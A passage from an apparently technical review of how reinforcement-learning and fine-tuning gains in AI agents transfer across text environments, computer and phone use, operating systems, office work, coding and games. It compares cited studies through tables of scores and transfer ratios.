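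Adding irrelevant text helps, but richness may not be the reason. The text made each state longer, but it also varied between attempts. That variety could explain the improvement equally well, because random distractions encourage a model to find the relevant part of a page rather than memorise its exact look. Comparing random text with the same long passage in every attempt would help to separate the two explanations.

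Fine-tuning before RL helped the model keep its WebShop skill but made its Sokoban skill easier to lose. After training in Sokoban, the shop-primed model's WebShop score dropped from 34.4 to 15.0, while the fine-tuned model's dropped only from 38.3 to 34.0. The fine-tuning data included WebShop sessions, and Liu and colleagues did not select only successful ones, so exposure to the environment alone may have made the skill harder to erase. The data did not include Sokoban, where the shop-primed model improved slightly after training in other environments, while the fine-tuned model fell from 14.1 to 9.8 after training in ALFWorld and to 9.0 after training in WebShop. Developers who fine-tune before RL therefore have to guess which skills users will need later.

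Having the model write out its reasoning before each action, as in the runs described so far, also helped. Liu and colleagues repeated those runs with the reasoning switched off in both training and testing. The shop-primed model's score rose from 73% to 77% in ALFWorld but fell from 15.2 to 0.8 in WebShop. The fine-tuned model trained in ALFWorld fell further in WebShop, from 30.5 to 1.0. The effect was smaller in most other pairs, and in some the model did better without reasoning. Liu and colleagues think that a model that acts without reasoning can succeed by learning shortcuts that work only in the training environment. That is plausible, but a model may also need to reason in an unfamiliar environment however it was trained, which could explain some of the difference.

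### Why one study found gains and the other losses

The choice of environments explains part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues included BabyAI, which benefited from training in nearly every other environment, and Liu and colleagues did not. But the two studies also disagree about WebShop and ALFWorld, which they both used.

| Study and starting model | Change in WebShop after training in ALFWorld | Change in ALFWorld after training in WebShop |
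|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, smaller Qwen2.5 | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, larger Qwen2.5 | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, shop-primed Llama | −19.2 | −15.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama | −7.8 | −4.9 |

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of this. The shop-primed model had just learned to use WebShop, so the 19-point fall in its WebShop score came from forgetting recent training. It still finished at about 15%, well above the original Llama model's score of close to zero. WebShop accounted for about two thirds of the shop-primed model's total held-out loss. Excluding WebShop, its average loss is 4.6 points, about the same as the fine-tuned model's. The Qwen2.5 models had no such recent skill to lose when they trained in a single environment.

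Forgetting is not always this severe. Xi and colleagues trained their larger model in WebShop until it stopped improving, then trained it elsewhere, and its WebShop score fell by at most 1.4 points. The shop-primed model had only 20 steps of training in WebShop. A skill that a model has only begun to learn may be easier to overwrite, although the two studies also used different models and software.

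Forgetting cannot explain all of the declines, because the Llama models also got worse at tasks they had never specially trained for. The shop-primed model lost 15.0 points in ALFWorld after more training in WebShop, and the fine-tuned model lost an average of 3.8 points in Sokoban. Qwen2.5 and Llama differ in their pretraining, which may have made one of them easier to disrupt. The studies also score WebShop differently. Xi and colleagues use a graded reward, so a partly right purchase can raise the score, while Liu and colleagues report the success rate. A model that learned to buy something roughly suitable could therefore improve on the first measure but not the second.

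The two studies agree much more closely on the size of transfer than on its direction. Average gains in the training environment ranged from 36 to 51 points, while average changes in other environments ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 3.4. In all four cases, less than a quarter of the improvement carried over to other environments on average. This counts against the idea that practice in any one environment makes a model a good agent in general. It is not evidence against the variety view, which also predicts little transfer from a single environment.

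### Small models and text environments

All these agents were small models released in 2024, and a few simulated environments poorly represent the work people give to agents. Both teams used the group method of RL, and Xi and colleagues mostly kept its default settings. Larger models and broader sets of tasks might give different results. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a model with 35 billion weights improved by 14.2 points at predicting a terminal's responses and by an average of 9.4 points in three other domains, a ratio of 0.66. However, predicting an environment is a different task from acting in one.

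Experiments from August 2026 suggest that in newer small models, training still transfers mainly between tasks with similar structures. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained copies of a Qwen3 model with four billion weights in six games of bargaining and scheduling, and tested every copy in all six. Direct training in Marketplace, a game in which the model haggles with a seller, raised its score from 0.174 to 0.838 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one game in which the players settle several issues at once helped with almost all the other games, but training on games that were not closely similar to any of the others did not help with any of them.

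Transfer may depend on the training method as well as the environment. In *State2State* (2026), ordinary RL on SciWorld's tasks transferred only a little to ALFWorld. Transfer was stronger when the researchers first explored SciWorld to collect situations and then trained the model to bring those situations about. Random exploration worked better than exploration by a strong language model. A model trained this way has to learn what many different actions do, including some that the usual tasks never require.

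The agents that Xi's and Liu's teams trained also read everything as text, which may have spared them some interference. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a set of environments in both text and image versions. They compared models trained in a single environment with one model trained in all of them together. Joint training lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images, although the tasks had the same rules. They also examined 200 failed attempts by a model that worked from images and found that it mainly failed because it misread the image or misunderstood how its actions would change the environment.

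## Screen reading and computer use

An agent that works from screenshots has to find things before it can use them. To total a column in the spreadsheet, the office model must recognise the cells and the toolbar, locate the empty cell under the last number, plan to put a formula there, and act by clicking and typing. The first two abilities, recognising and locating, make up screen reading. A score for whole tasks combines all four, although training may improve only one.

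The four skills probably transfer differently. Nearly every program has things to click, so practice clicking buttons in a calculator should help in a spreadsheet. Knowing which menu holds the filter settings helps only in that program and others with similar menus. Planning may need little computer-use training, since pretraining text includes many instructions for using software.

### A calculator and a text editor

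The results of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use computers surprised Anthropic's researchers in 2024. The training used only programs such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The model looked at a screenshot and counted how many pixels to move the cursor. Anthropic called accurate counting critical because the model struggled to give mouse commands without it. After the training, Claude could turn a written request into a series of steps in other software, and it sometimes corrected itself and tried again when it met an obstacle.

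On OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time. The next-best model that worked from screenshots scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70–75%. Anthropic did not publish a score from before the training, so outsiders can't calculate how much training on the calculator and the text editor contributed. Anthropic partly credited Claude's other skills, including those from earlier work on images and tools. It also wrote that computer use mainly lets AI systems apply "their existing cognitive skills", which is close to the pretraining view. That remark came in a discussion of whether the release needed stricter safeguards, and it was based on a risk assessment rather than an experiment on transfer.

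Still, the account is plausible. If Claude could already plan the work and lacked only the ability to click a chosen point on the screen, it could learn that from a calculator nearly as well as from any other program.

Scores have since risen to about the human level. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin et al., 2026) lists 73.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 73.1% for Kimi K2.6 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The list leaves out the newest closed models, so the best score is probably higher. Developers seldom disclose which programs and tasks they trained on, so this rise can't be credited to transfer. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) attributes the progress of the last two years to large amounts of automatically generated practice at locating targets, followed by RL in many software environments and work on speed. If this is right, much of the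 improvement came from training on computer use itself.

### Preparing a model with mathematics

In *Breaking the Data Barrier*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared eleven kinds of data that might prepare a model for computer use. They started from Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images. They trained each copy of the model on one kind of data, usually 150,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it in the same way on about 56,000 recorded steps from websites and phone apps. A control copy had only the fine-tuning.

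They tested every copy on 211 tasks from WebArena, a set of locally hosted websites, and 111 tasks from AndroidWorld, which uses real Android apps. WebArena also has a progress rate, which gives credit for completing parts of a task. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Preparatory data | WebArena success | WebArena progress | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 6.2 | 26.3 | 9.0 |
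| Questions about charts and documents | 6.2 | 24.6 | 15.3 |
| Reading documents and other images | 7.6 | 28.7 | 14.0 |
| Screen perception | 7.1 | 27.4 | 14.0 |
| Turning web screenshots into code | 6.6 | 28.0 | 9.9 |
| Agent sessions in a simulated household | 8.5 | 30.8 | 13.5 |
| Mathematics with images | 8.5 | 30.4 | 15.3 |
| Conversations about images | 9.0 | 30.0 | 12.6 |
| Text mathematics | 10.9 | 31.9 | 14.4 |
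| Olympiad mathematics, text only | 8.5 | 31.5 | 13.1 |
| Reasoning about code | 9.0 | 29.2 | 14.9 |
| Text records of web tasks | 9.5 | 31.3 | 9.0 |
| Mixture of mathematics and code | 9.5 | 34.3 | 21.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that screen-perception data, which other developers use widely, has a fairly limited effect, while text-only mathematics data helps a great deal. On WebArena, screen-perception data raised the number of successes from 13 to 15, and mathematics data raised it to 23. On AndroidWorld, the results for the two differed by less than one task, and both were far above the control. The evidence that perception data has little effect therefore comes mainly from WebArena, with some support from the screenshot-to-code data, which helped little on either test.

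The 5.6% WebArena gain from text mathematics reported in the paper's abstract is the rise in the progress rate. The success rate rose by 4.7 points. Training on the mixture raised the progress rate by 8.0 points but the success rate by only 3.3.

Even the WebArena result is uncertain, because a gap of eight tasks out of 211 could be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 8.5% for what looks like the same text-mathematics run, which would put that run only three tasks ahead of screen perception.

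The design also made it hard to detect any benefit from better screen reading. The model being tested only described each action, for example "click the Issues tab", and a separate model, UGround, turned the description into coordinates. Training that made the first model better at locating targets could not have raised its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect may also have been small because Qwen2-VL had already trained on screen-perception data. Their experiment therefore mostly tests planning. In one task, posting a question on Reddit, the control copy and the copy trained on text mathematics both went to the wrong page. The control scrolled up and down without making progress, while the other copy noted that it could see no submit button and looked for one.

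Every comparison with the control has a further problem. To keep training stable, Zhang and colleagues mixed the recorded interface steps into the preparatory data, so the prepared copies practised on interfaces in both stages and the control in only one. Some of each gain may come from this extra practice. Text mathematics raised AndroidWorld success only when the preparatory data included the interface steps. Without them, AndroidWorld success stayed at 9.0%, while WebArena success rose to 9.0% but the progress rate there fell below the control's. Mathematics with images still raised AndroidWorld success to 14.9% without the interface steps, but it did not improve WebArena success.

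### New requests, new tasks and new apps

A phone agent may encounter a new request, a new kind of task or a new app. AndroidWorld can test these cases separately because it generates tasks from templates. One template might be adding a contact, with a different name and number in each instance. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 905 instances of 62 templates in 12 apps.

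Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoAdapt-GUI* that training added 26.1 points on unseen instances but only 8.3 in unseen apps. Gu and colleagues also found unseen templates much harder than unseen instances. If the gain on unseen instances counts as the held-in gain, the transfer ratio for new apps is 8.3 ÷ 26.1, or 0.32. Xi and colleagues found ratios of 0.07 and 0.08 between text environments. But their models trained in one environment at a time, while the *CoAdapt-GUI* model trained in 12 apps, and the new apps had the same touchscreen and operating system as those 12.

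RL on eight tasks in each of five previously unseen apps raised the success rate in those apps from 27.1% to 37.5%, or five more successes in 48 tests. However, the test tasks came from the same templates as the training tasks. Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with another model and 13 new apps, but used different templates for training and testing. The success rate rose only from 38.6% to 40.0%.

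Giving the agent written notes worked better in the same experiment. The notes covered procedures, common mistakes and ways to check that a task was finished. Notes from similar apps in the original training set raised success to 43.3% with no practice in the new apps. When the agent added to the notes from its own attempts, success reached 48.1%, and combining this with RL raised it to 52.9%. The notes described general procedures and left out details such as button names and coordinates. RL on a few tasks doesn't filter out such details, and most of what the model learned from it was apparently specific to those tasks.

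Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, kept the task fixed and changed only the app. For example, an agent might have to set an alarm for six o'clock in several clock apps. They used 52 apps and checked that a person could complete every task with the same basic actions as the agent. Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the apps that AndroidWorld uses and 27.3% in the new ones. Strong models lost more than weak ones. On tasks taken from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 81.1% to 52.1%.

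The drop is an imperfect measure of transfer, because the new apps may be harder and nobody outside the developers knows which apps most of these agents had trained on. *UI-Voyager* (2026), which describes one of the agents, reports training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on more than 7,000 tasks generated from AndroidWorld. Tran and colleagues did not test that starting model, but they did test an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, which gives a rough comparison.

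| Success rate, % | UI-Voyager | Larger Qwen3-VL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld task, original app | 53.9 | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| AndroidWorld task, new app | 28.6 | 17.7 | 10.9 |
| New task, original app | 23.2 | 21.4 | 1.8 |
| New task, new app | 19.1 | 15.7 | 3.4 |

UI-Voyager kept about a third of its advantage over the comparison model when the app changed and almost none when the task changed, so it seems to have learned AndroidWorld's tasks more than its apps. This is only one agent, and the comparison model differs in size, but the result is a reason to be cautious about high scores on a test when the training tasks came from the same templates.

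Tran and colleagues also tried to find which part of computer use fails in a new app. They gave five agents a short plan, written from the request alone, that mentioned no particular app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 in the other five, and the plans did not close the gap between old and new apps. This suggests that the agents could often work out roughly what to do but could not find or operate the controls, although some of the plans may have been poor.

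Examining the failures directly was less informative. Gemini, used as a judge, attributed most of them to planning, while a Qwen model attributed most to locating and acting. Gemini's labels matched human labels in 45% of cases and Qwen's in 36%. Dividing the task into reading, locating, planning and acting is useful for designing experiments, but it is hard to tell from a failed attempt which part went wrong.

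### From Ubuntu to Windows

Changing the operating system changes the programs, layout and system commands, but much of the work stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained OS-Helix on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and tested it on Windows without giving it any Windows training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 31,000 samples from successful sessions and 40,000 general examples, then used RL. The trained agent could use the screen or run code, and running code often makes it easier to change files and settings. The figures are success rates in percent.

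| | Ubuntu (OSWorld-Verified) | Windows (WindowsAgentArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, screen only | 46.6 | 40.8 |
| Starting model, code allowed | 46.5 | 56.4 |
| After fine-tuning, code allowed | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| After fine-tuning and RL, code allowed | 66.4 | 63.9 |

The paper reports a gain of 23 points on Windows over the starting model limited to using the screen. Nearly 16 of those points came from letting the starting model run code, before any training. Fine-tuning added 1.5 points and RL about 6. When the models before and after training can all run code, the transfer ratio from Ubuntu to Windows is 0.09 for fine-tuning alone and 0.37 for fine-tuning and RL together.

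Fine-tuning may have added so little on Windows because the model could already benefit from code there. On Ubuntu, access to code had made no difference before training, so the model had more to learn. The fine-tuned model also applied some Ubuntu habits on Windows. In failed attempts there, it often had the right general strategy but wrote commands in the style of Bash, the Linux command language.

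RL, by contrast, helped more on Windows than on Ubuntu, where it added less than 4 points. But the Windows result was very uneven. Success rose by 26 points on tasks with a media player and fell by 17 on tasks involving Windows system settings, so the larger gain on Windows, while remarkable, may not hold up.

Transfer between applications on Ubuntu was much stronger. Yang and colleagues removed every training sample from the nine application domains that OSWorld tests, which cut the desktop data from about 31,000 samples to 17,000. The fine-tuned model's score fell only from 62.8% to 62.3%. By the measure used in the text-editor experiment, training on other applications gave 97% of the benefit of the full training. Thorndike attributed transfer to shared elements, and code is a good candidate here because the same commands can handle files from many applications. When Yang and colleagues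 did not let the fine-tuned model use code, its score dropped to 52.1%.

Better screen reading does not explain the gains. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on the same data. Its OSWorld success rate with code allowed rose from 32.7% to 50.6%, but its scores on two tests of locating targets on a screen fell slightly, from 61.4 to 57.2 and from 95.1 to 93.5.

Evidence from phones on transfer between platforms is mixed. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with RL on live iPhone apps and tested them on Android. The eight-billion-parameter agents scored nearly seven times as high as a baseline trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the baseline scored at most about 14%, and a large multiple of a low score may be a modest gain in percentage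 points.

*OpenMobile-2* (2026) reports narrower benefits from RL. In an environment aligned with the training, RL raised the success rate by 2.4 points for a smaller model and 2.8 for a larger one. The larger model also gained 2.2 points on real phones, but gains on other tests were limited. Supervised fine-tuning that included direct calls to app functions, as well as taps and swipes, generalized better. On tasks with tools absent from the training, the two models then succeeded 27.5% and 45.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 35.0% after fine-tuning on screen actions alone.

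### From software to physical tasks

In November 2026 Aggarwal and Welleck made the much broader claim that the skills agents learn on software "already carry over to embodied tasks", which involve perceiving and acting in physical surroundings. They built programs that displayed a scene and provided controls for moving through it or selecting objects. A computer-use agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, operated these programs with a mouse and keyboard. Without tuning for particular competitions, the agent placed first in a competition on marking parts of a 3D scene, second in one on picking out objects in video, and third and sixth in two on navigation.

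These are impressive results for a general-purpose agent, but they don't show whether computer-use training was responsible, because the experiment doesn't compare the same model with and without that training. Gemini also trained on other data, including images, and could have learned from that to recognise a drawer handle or follow directions to a kitchen.

The software also did some of the difficult work. In the 3D competition, the agent clicked on part of the scene, and specialist models identified its exact boundaries. One of these models had been fine-tuned on the dataset from which the competition took its tasks. In the video competition, another specialist model, SAM3, outlined the chosen objects and tracked them from frame to frame. The agent still had to choose the right object and check the result.

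One of Aggarwal and Welleck's comparisons makes clicking skill look less important. They gave the same model the same operations through a text interface, with no mouse or keyboard. In all four kinds of task, its scores with text were within four points of its scores with the screen, and the screen version was ahead in only two. Computer-use training could still have improved the model's exploration or its understanding of images, which both versions need.

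Aggarwal and Welleck also trained an ordinary image-and-language model with nine billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations of two simulated robot tasks. It succeeded in 56% of attempts. π0.5, a model designed for robots, succeeded in 59% after training on the same demonstrations. This is good evidence that a general model can learn to control a robot by writing its actions as text. But the model learned from robot demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much practice with ordinary software would have helped.

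## Whether varied training and stronger models extend the reach

Small models trained in one text environment improved less than a tenth as much in other environments as in the one they trained in. Developers now train models many times larger on hundreds or thousands of different tasks, and both changes might help skills generalize. Any improvement could come from the range of tasks, as the variety view holds, or from the stronger starting model, as the pretraining view holds. Most recent experiments changed both at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

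### From office work to software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks. The tasks fall into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, scheduling, web research and file management, but none involves software engineering. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. The original model rarely finished a task, so RL would have had few successes to reward. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 high-scoring sessions by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, then ran one pass of RL over the same 363 tasks.

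The model was tested on 40 new tasks from the same collection, to measure the held-in gain, and on five outside benchmarks. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | As in training | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
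| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in real codebases | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line jobs | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The five outside gains average 5.4 points, so

transfer ratio = 5.4 ÷ 17.5 = 0.31

For the two software benchmarks alone (the last two rows), the average gain is 4.3 points and the ratio is 0.25.

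These ratios are three or four times as high as those of the small models that Xi and colleagues trained in one environment, but mainly because the office model's held-in gain was less than half of theirs. Its gain was smaller partly because it had to meet all of a task's criteria to pass. The average gains elsewhere were much closer, at 5.4 points for the office model and 3.3 or 3.4 for the small ones. The office model's held-in gain is also uncertain because it was measured on only 40 tasks, of which the model passed 4 before training and 11 after. A rough 95% interval for that gain runs from 1 to 34 points, and at 34 points the ratio would be 0.16.

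The experiment also can't show that variety was responsible, because that would require comparing the model with a second copy trained for as long on a single category. Mehta and colleagues did find one hint in favour of variety. When they continued RL for a second and third pass over the same tasks, the model stopped improving and then got worse. They suspect new tasks would have helped more than repetition, but they did not try any.

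### Changed habits

A companion paper by the same team, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), compared the original and trained models on the same 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to see how the model's behaviour had changed.

| Behaviour on software tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test of the code | 37.5% | 73.3% |
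| Average point in the attempt at which the first test came | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Attempts with further editing after a passed test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of retrieved text that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 416 | 112 |

The trained model tested its work about twice as often and started testing earlier. It also wrote much shorter changes, though shorter isn't necessarily better. The habit of testing carried over more fully than success did, with the share of attempts that included a test rising by 36 percentage points and the share that solved the task rising by 6.

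Ritchie and colleagues also compared sessions on 103 tasks that only the trained model solved, and found similar changes in office work and software. In one office task, the agent had to check a library's history books against records in several files. The original model extracted 44 books and looked over its list, but never checked whether it was complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. In a software task, the agent had to reorganise a component that other parts of the program used. The original model checked only that the new functions were available, while the trained model searched for code that still called the old functions.

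These examples make it plausible that the model learned to check its work in a way that doesn't depend on the subject. But another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, first found the differences, and the researchers worked out their categories while reading the cases. They also looked only at tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they would have missed any tasks where the new habits did harm.

It is also unclear where the habits came from. The model may have picked them up by imitating Kimi K2.6, and the experiment did not test fine-tuning and RL separately. The reward encouraged effort as well as results. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn 0.40 by making six tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally, so one that met a tenth of the criteria might score 0.40 instead of 0.10. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement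 may come from the model attempting and finishing more tasks.

Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain, was not entirely new to the model either. The training environments reused some of its tools, and the researchers had considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the starting model and the teacher. Without Toolathlon, the overall ratio falls to 0.25. All the results come from a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that its benefits are broad. Still, scores rose on all five outside benchmarks, and shared content does not easily explain the gains in software.

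### Longer coding jobs and unfamiliar harnesses

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (October 2026), three of the same researchers, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, tested how far training transfers within one field. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model that its developer had already specialised for programming, and trained it on 1,000 tasks that involved changing a real codebase and 700 command-line tasks. This time they used only RL, so imitation of a teacher can't explain the results.

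The reward was the share of requested changes that passed hidden tests, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. In the training harness, the model could do everything by typing commands. Four of the six benchmarks used a similar harness, and the other two used harnesses the model had not seen in training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
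|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Similar | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Similar | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | New | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Similar | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Similar | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | New | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Most of the individual gains are uncertain, but together they are convincing. The pooled gain over five benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 4 is mostly a revision of Terminal-Bench 3) is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The pooled gain is also statistically significant for benchmarks released after the researchers had collected the training tasks, so the training can't have been designed around those benchmarks.

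The evidence for transfer to new harnesses is weaker. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the researchers took the original model's score from an outside evaluator instead of running the model themselves. Unlike the training tasks, SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems that can take many hours. The model completed one of 20 before training and five after. This is encouraging for transfer to longer work, but four extra successes could be luck.

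Much of the trained model's improvement seems to have come from finishing work that the original model had nearly completed. On DeepSWE, where tasks involve adding new features to existing programs, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task, it wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model followed the specification and passed all 137.

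Some of the habits also appeared in unfamiliar technical areas. One SWE-Marathon task was to write a program that decompresses files, but the agent had no standard tool for producing compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote its own compressor, then checked that its decompressor recovered the original data. None of the training tasks involved a compressor, but all of them required the model to judge its work without seeing the tests used to grade it.

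Mehta and colleagues do not report a score on unseen tasks from the training collection, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated for this experiment. The results support broad transfer within programming but provide no evidence about office work.

### One simulated company and 13,000 puzzles

An earlier Surge AI study suggests that training in a single environment can carry over well in a large model, so variety may not matter most. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, as a customer support agent for an imaginary seller of computer parts. The company has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, which the agent reaches through 23 tools.

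One pass of RL over 1,000 tasks raised the success rate on 150 unseen tasks in this environment from 25.4% to 36.8%, a gain of 11.4 points. Scores on four outside tests rose by an average of 5.2 points, or 0.45 times the gain in the environment. One of these tests, the retail part of τ²-Bench, also covers customer service for a shop. Two others measure function calling, and scores on them were above 90% before training, which left little room for improvement.

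Toolathlon is the most informative of the four, because its tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments. The success rate there rose 6.8 points, from 18.8% to 25.6%, averaged over three runs. The office training added 9.6 points on the same benchmark, but it started from a different model and used some of the benchmark's own tools. On this evidence, training in one detailed environment can produce a fair part of the gain that came from training on 27 categories of task. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism, quality and diversity of the company's tasks, but they did not train on a simpler version of the environment to check.

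CodeGym is at the other extreme, with about 13,000 small environments that Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) made from programming problems in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*. In each one, the agent solves the problem by calling tools instead of writing a program. For example, one environment asks for the number in a sorted list that is closest to 8. The agent can't see the list, so it has to look up one position at a time and then submit an answer.

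Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these puzzles raised its success rate on unseen ones from 30.1% to 81.0%. Its average score on six outside tests rose from 42.3 to 49.6, and the ratio of this gain to the gain on unseen puzzles is 0.14. Two of the six tests measure knowledge and logic in a single answer. On the other four, where the model acts as an agent, the average gain is 9.4 points and the ratio is 0.18.

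| Training | Starting model, billions of weights | Held-in gain | Average held-out gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five text environments | 7 | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| 13,000 puzzle environments | 32 | 50.9 | 7.3 | 0.14 |
| Office tasks in 27 categories | 122 | 17.5 | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| One simulated company | 357 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 0.45 |

The ratio rises with the size of the starting model but does not track the number of environments. This is weak evidence for the pretraining view, because the held-out gains do not rise steadily with size. The two larger models have high ratios mainly because they gained less on the kind of task they trained on. The outside tests also differ from row to row.

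ALFWorld, a simulated household, allows a somewhat closer comparison. Xi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately in each of their four other environments, and its ALFWorld score fell by an average of 1.4 points. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size gained 7.7 points on ALFWorld after CodeGym training. This fits the view that varied training generalizes better, since nothing in CodeGym resembles a household. But the CodeGym result comes from only 50 ALFWorld problems, and the two studies' models had different scores before training (26.6 and 43.6), so their test set-ups must have differed.

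Du and colleagues also tested imitation as an alternative to RL. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful sessions raised its average on outside tasks by 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 after RL. Fine-tuning it on ready-made solutions lowered that average by 1.0 point. Kimi K2.6's sessions could therefore account for much of the office model's transfer.

### Broad tasks compared with search and code

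*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compared broad training with narrower training more directly. For this work, an AI agent built 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks. In one task, the model plans a three-day trip on which the spending limits for meals and tickets depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such plans are hard to find but easy for a program to check.

The developers trained a fine-tuned version of the model with RL on these tasks alone. Its scores improved substantially on three tests of tool use: τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A related model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, was trained with RL only on search and code, which did not improve its scores on the same tests.

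The comparison favours broad training, but the developers show the results only in a graph and do not say whether the two models had the same amount of RL. The broad tasks also resemble the tests more closely. Each has its own set of functions for the model to work out and call, much like the tests, whereas search and coding use the same few tools every time. The broad training may have worked because it was more relevant to the tests.

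The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes nearly the opposite result for code. It reports that large-scale RL on coding tasks also improved the model on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Coding tasks evidently don't always produce narrow gains, and either the two models' different starting points or their different training could explain the disagreement.

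### What a stronger starting model adds

Du and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same puzzles, which gives a more direct test of the pretraining view.

| Billions of weights | Outside average before | Outside average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 35.9 | 40.5 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 42.3 | 49.6 | 7.3 |
| 72 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 4.1 |

They conclude that larger models benefit more. This holds up to 32 billion weights, but the largest model gained less than the 32-billion model. Part of the reason is that it already scored 80.4 in ALFWorld, which left less room to improve. Without ALFWorld, its average gain is still smaller, at 4.4 points compared with 5.9 for the 32-billion model. It also trained for half as many steps, because its reward levelled off sooner. The larger models did better on the training puzzles too, so their bigger gains on other tasks don't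 necessarily mean that a larger share of the learning carried over.

*Playing with Fire* found a sharper contrast in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what they hold from other players' hints. The study compared models across three harnesses that reveal different amounts about the state of the game. A four-billion-parameter model improved a great deal in harnesses that supplied plenty of information but failed in one that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one harness sometimes made the model worse in another that it had also trained in.

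A model with 120 billion weights, trained in a comparable way, improved on every harness left out of its training. It was better at Hanabi than the small model before training, and the researchers concluded that transfer is "gated by pre-RL task competence". The pretraining view predicts this, but the two models compared differ greatly in size as well as in knowledge of Hanabi. Teaching the small model the game first and then repeating the experiment would help separate the effects of size and knowledge. The experiment also tests only near transfer, since the harness was all that changed.

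Training on Hanabi can improve small models at other tasks. An earlier study, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), reports that a four-billion-parameter model trained on only 160 games improved on tasks outside Hanabi. In *Playing with Fire*, the small model also practised on 10,000 difficult puzzles about what each player could know. The share of hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi that it solved at least once in eight tries rose from 15% to 37%, and then to 61% after more Hanabi training.

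Practising the puzzles also helped the model learn Hanabi faster later, with about half as many training steps needed to reach the same reward. Bransford and Schwartz thought ordinary tests of transfer miss this kind of benefit in people. A developer who tested the small model only in a new harness would have concluded that its training had been useless.

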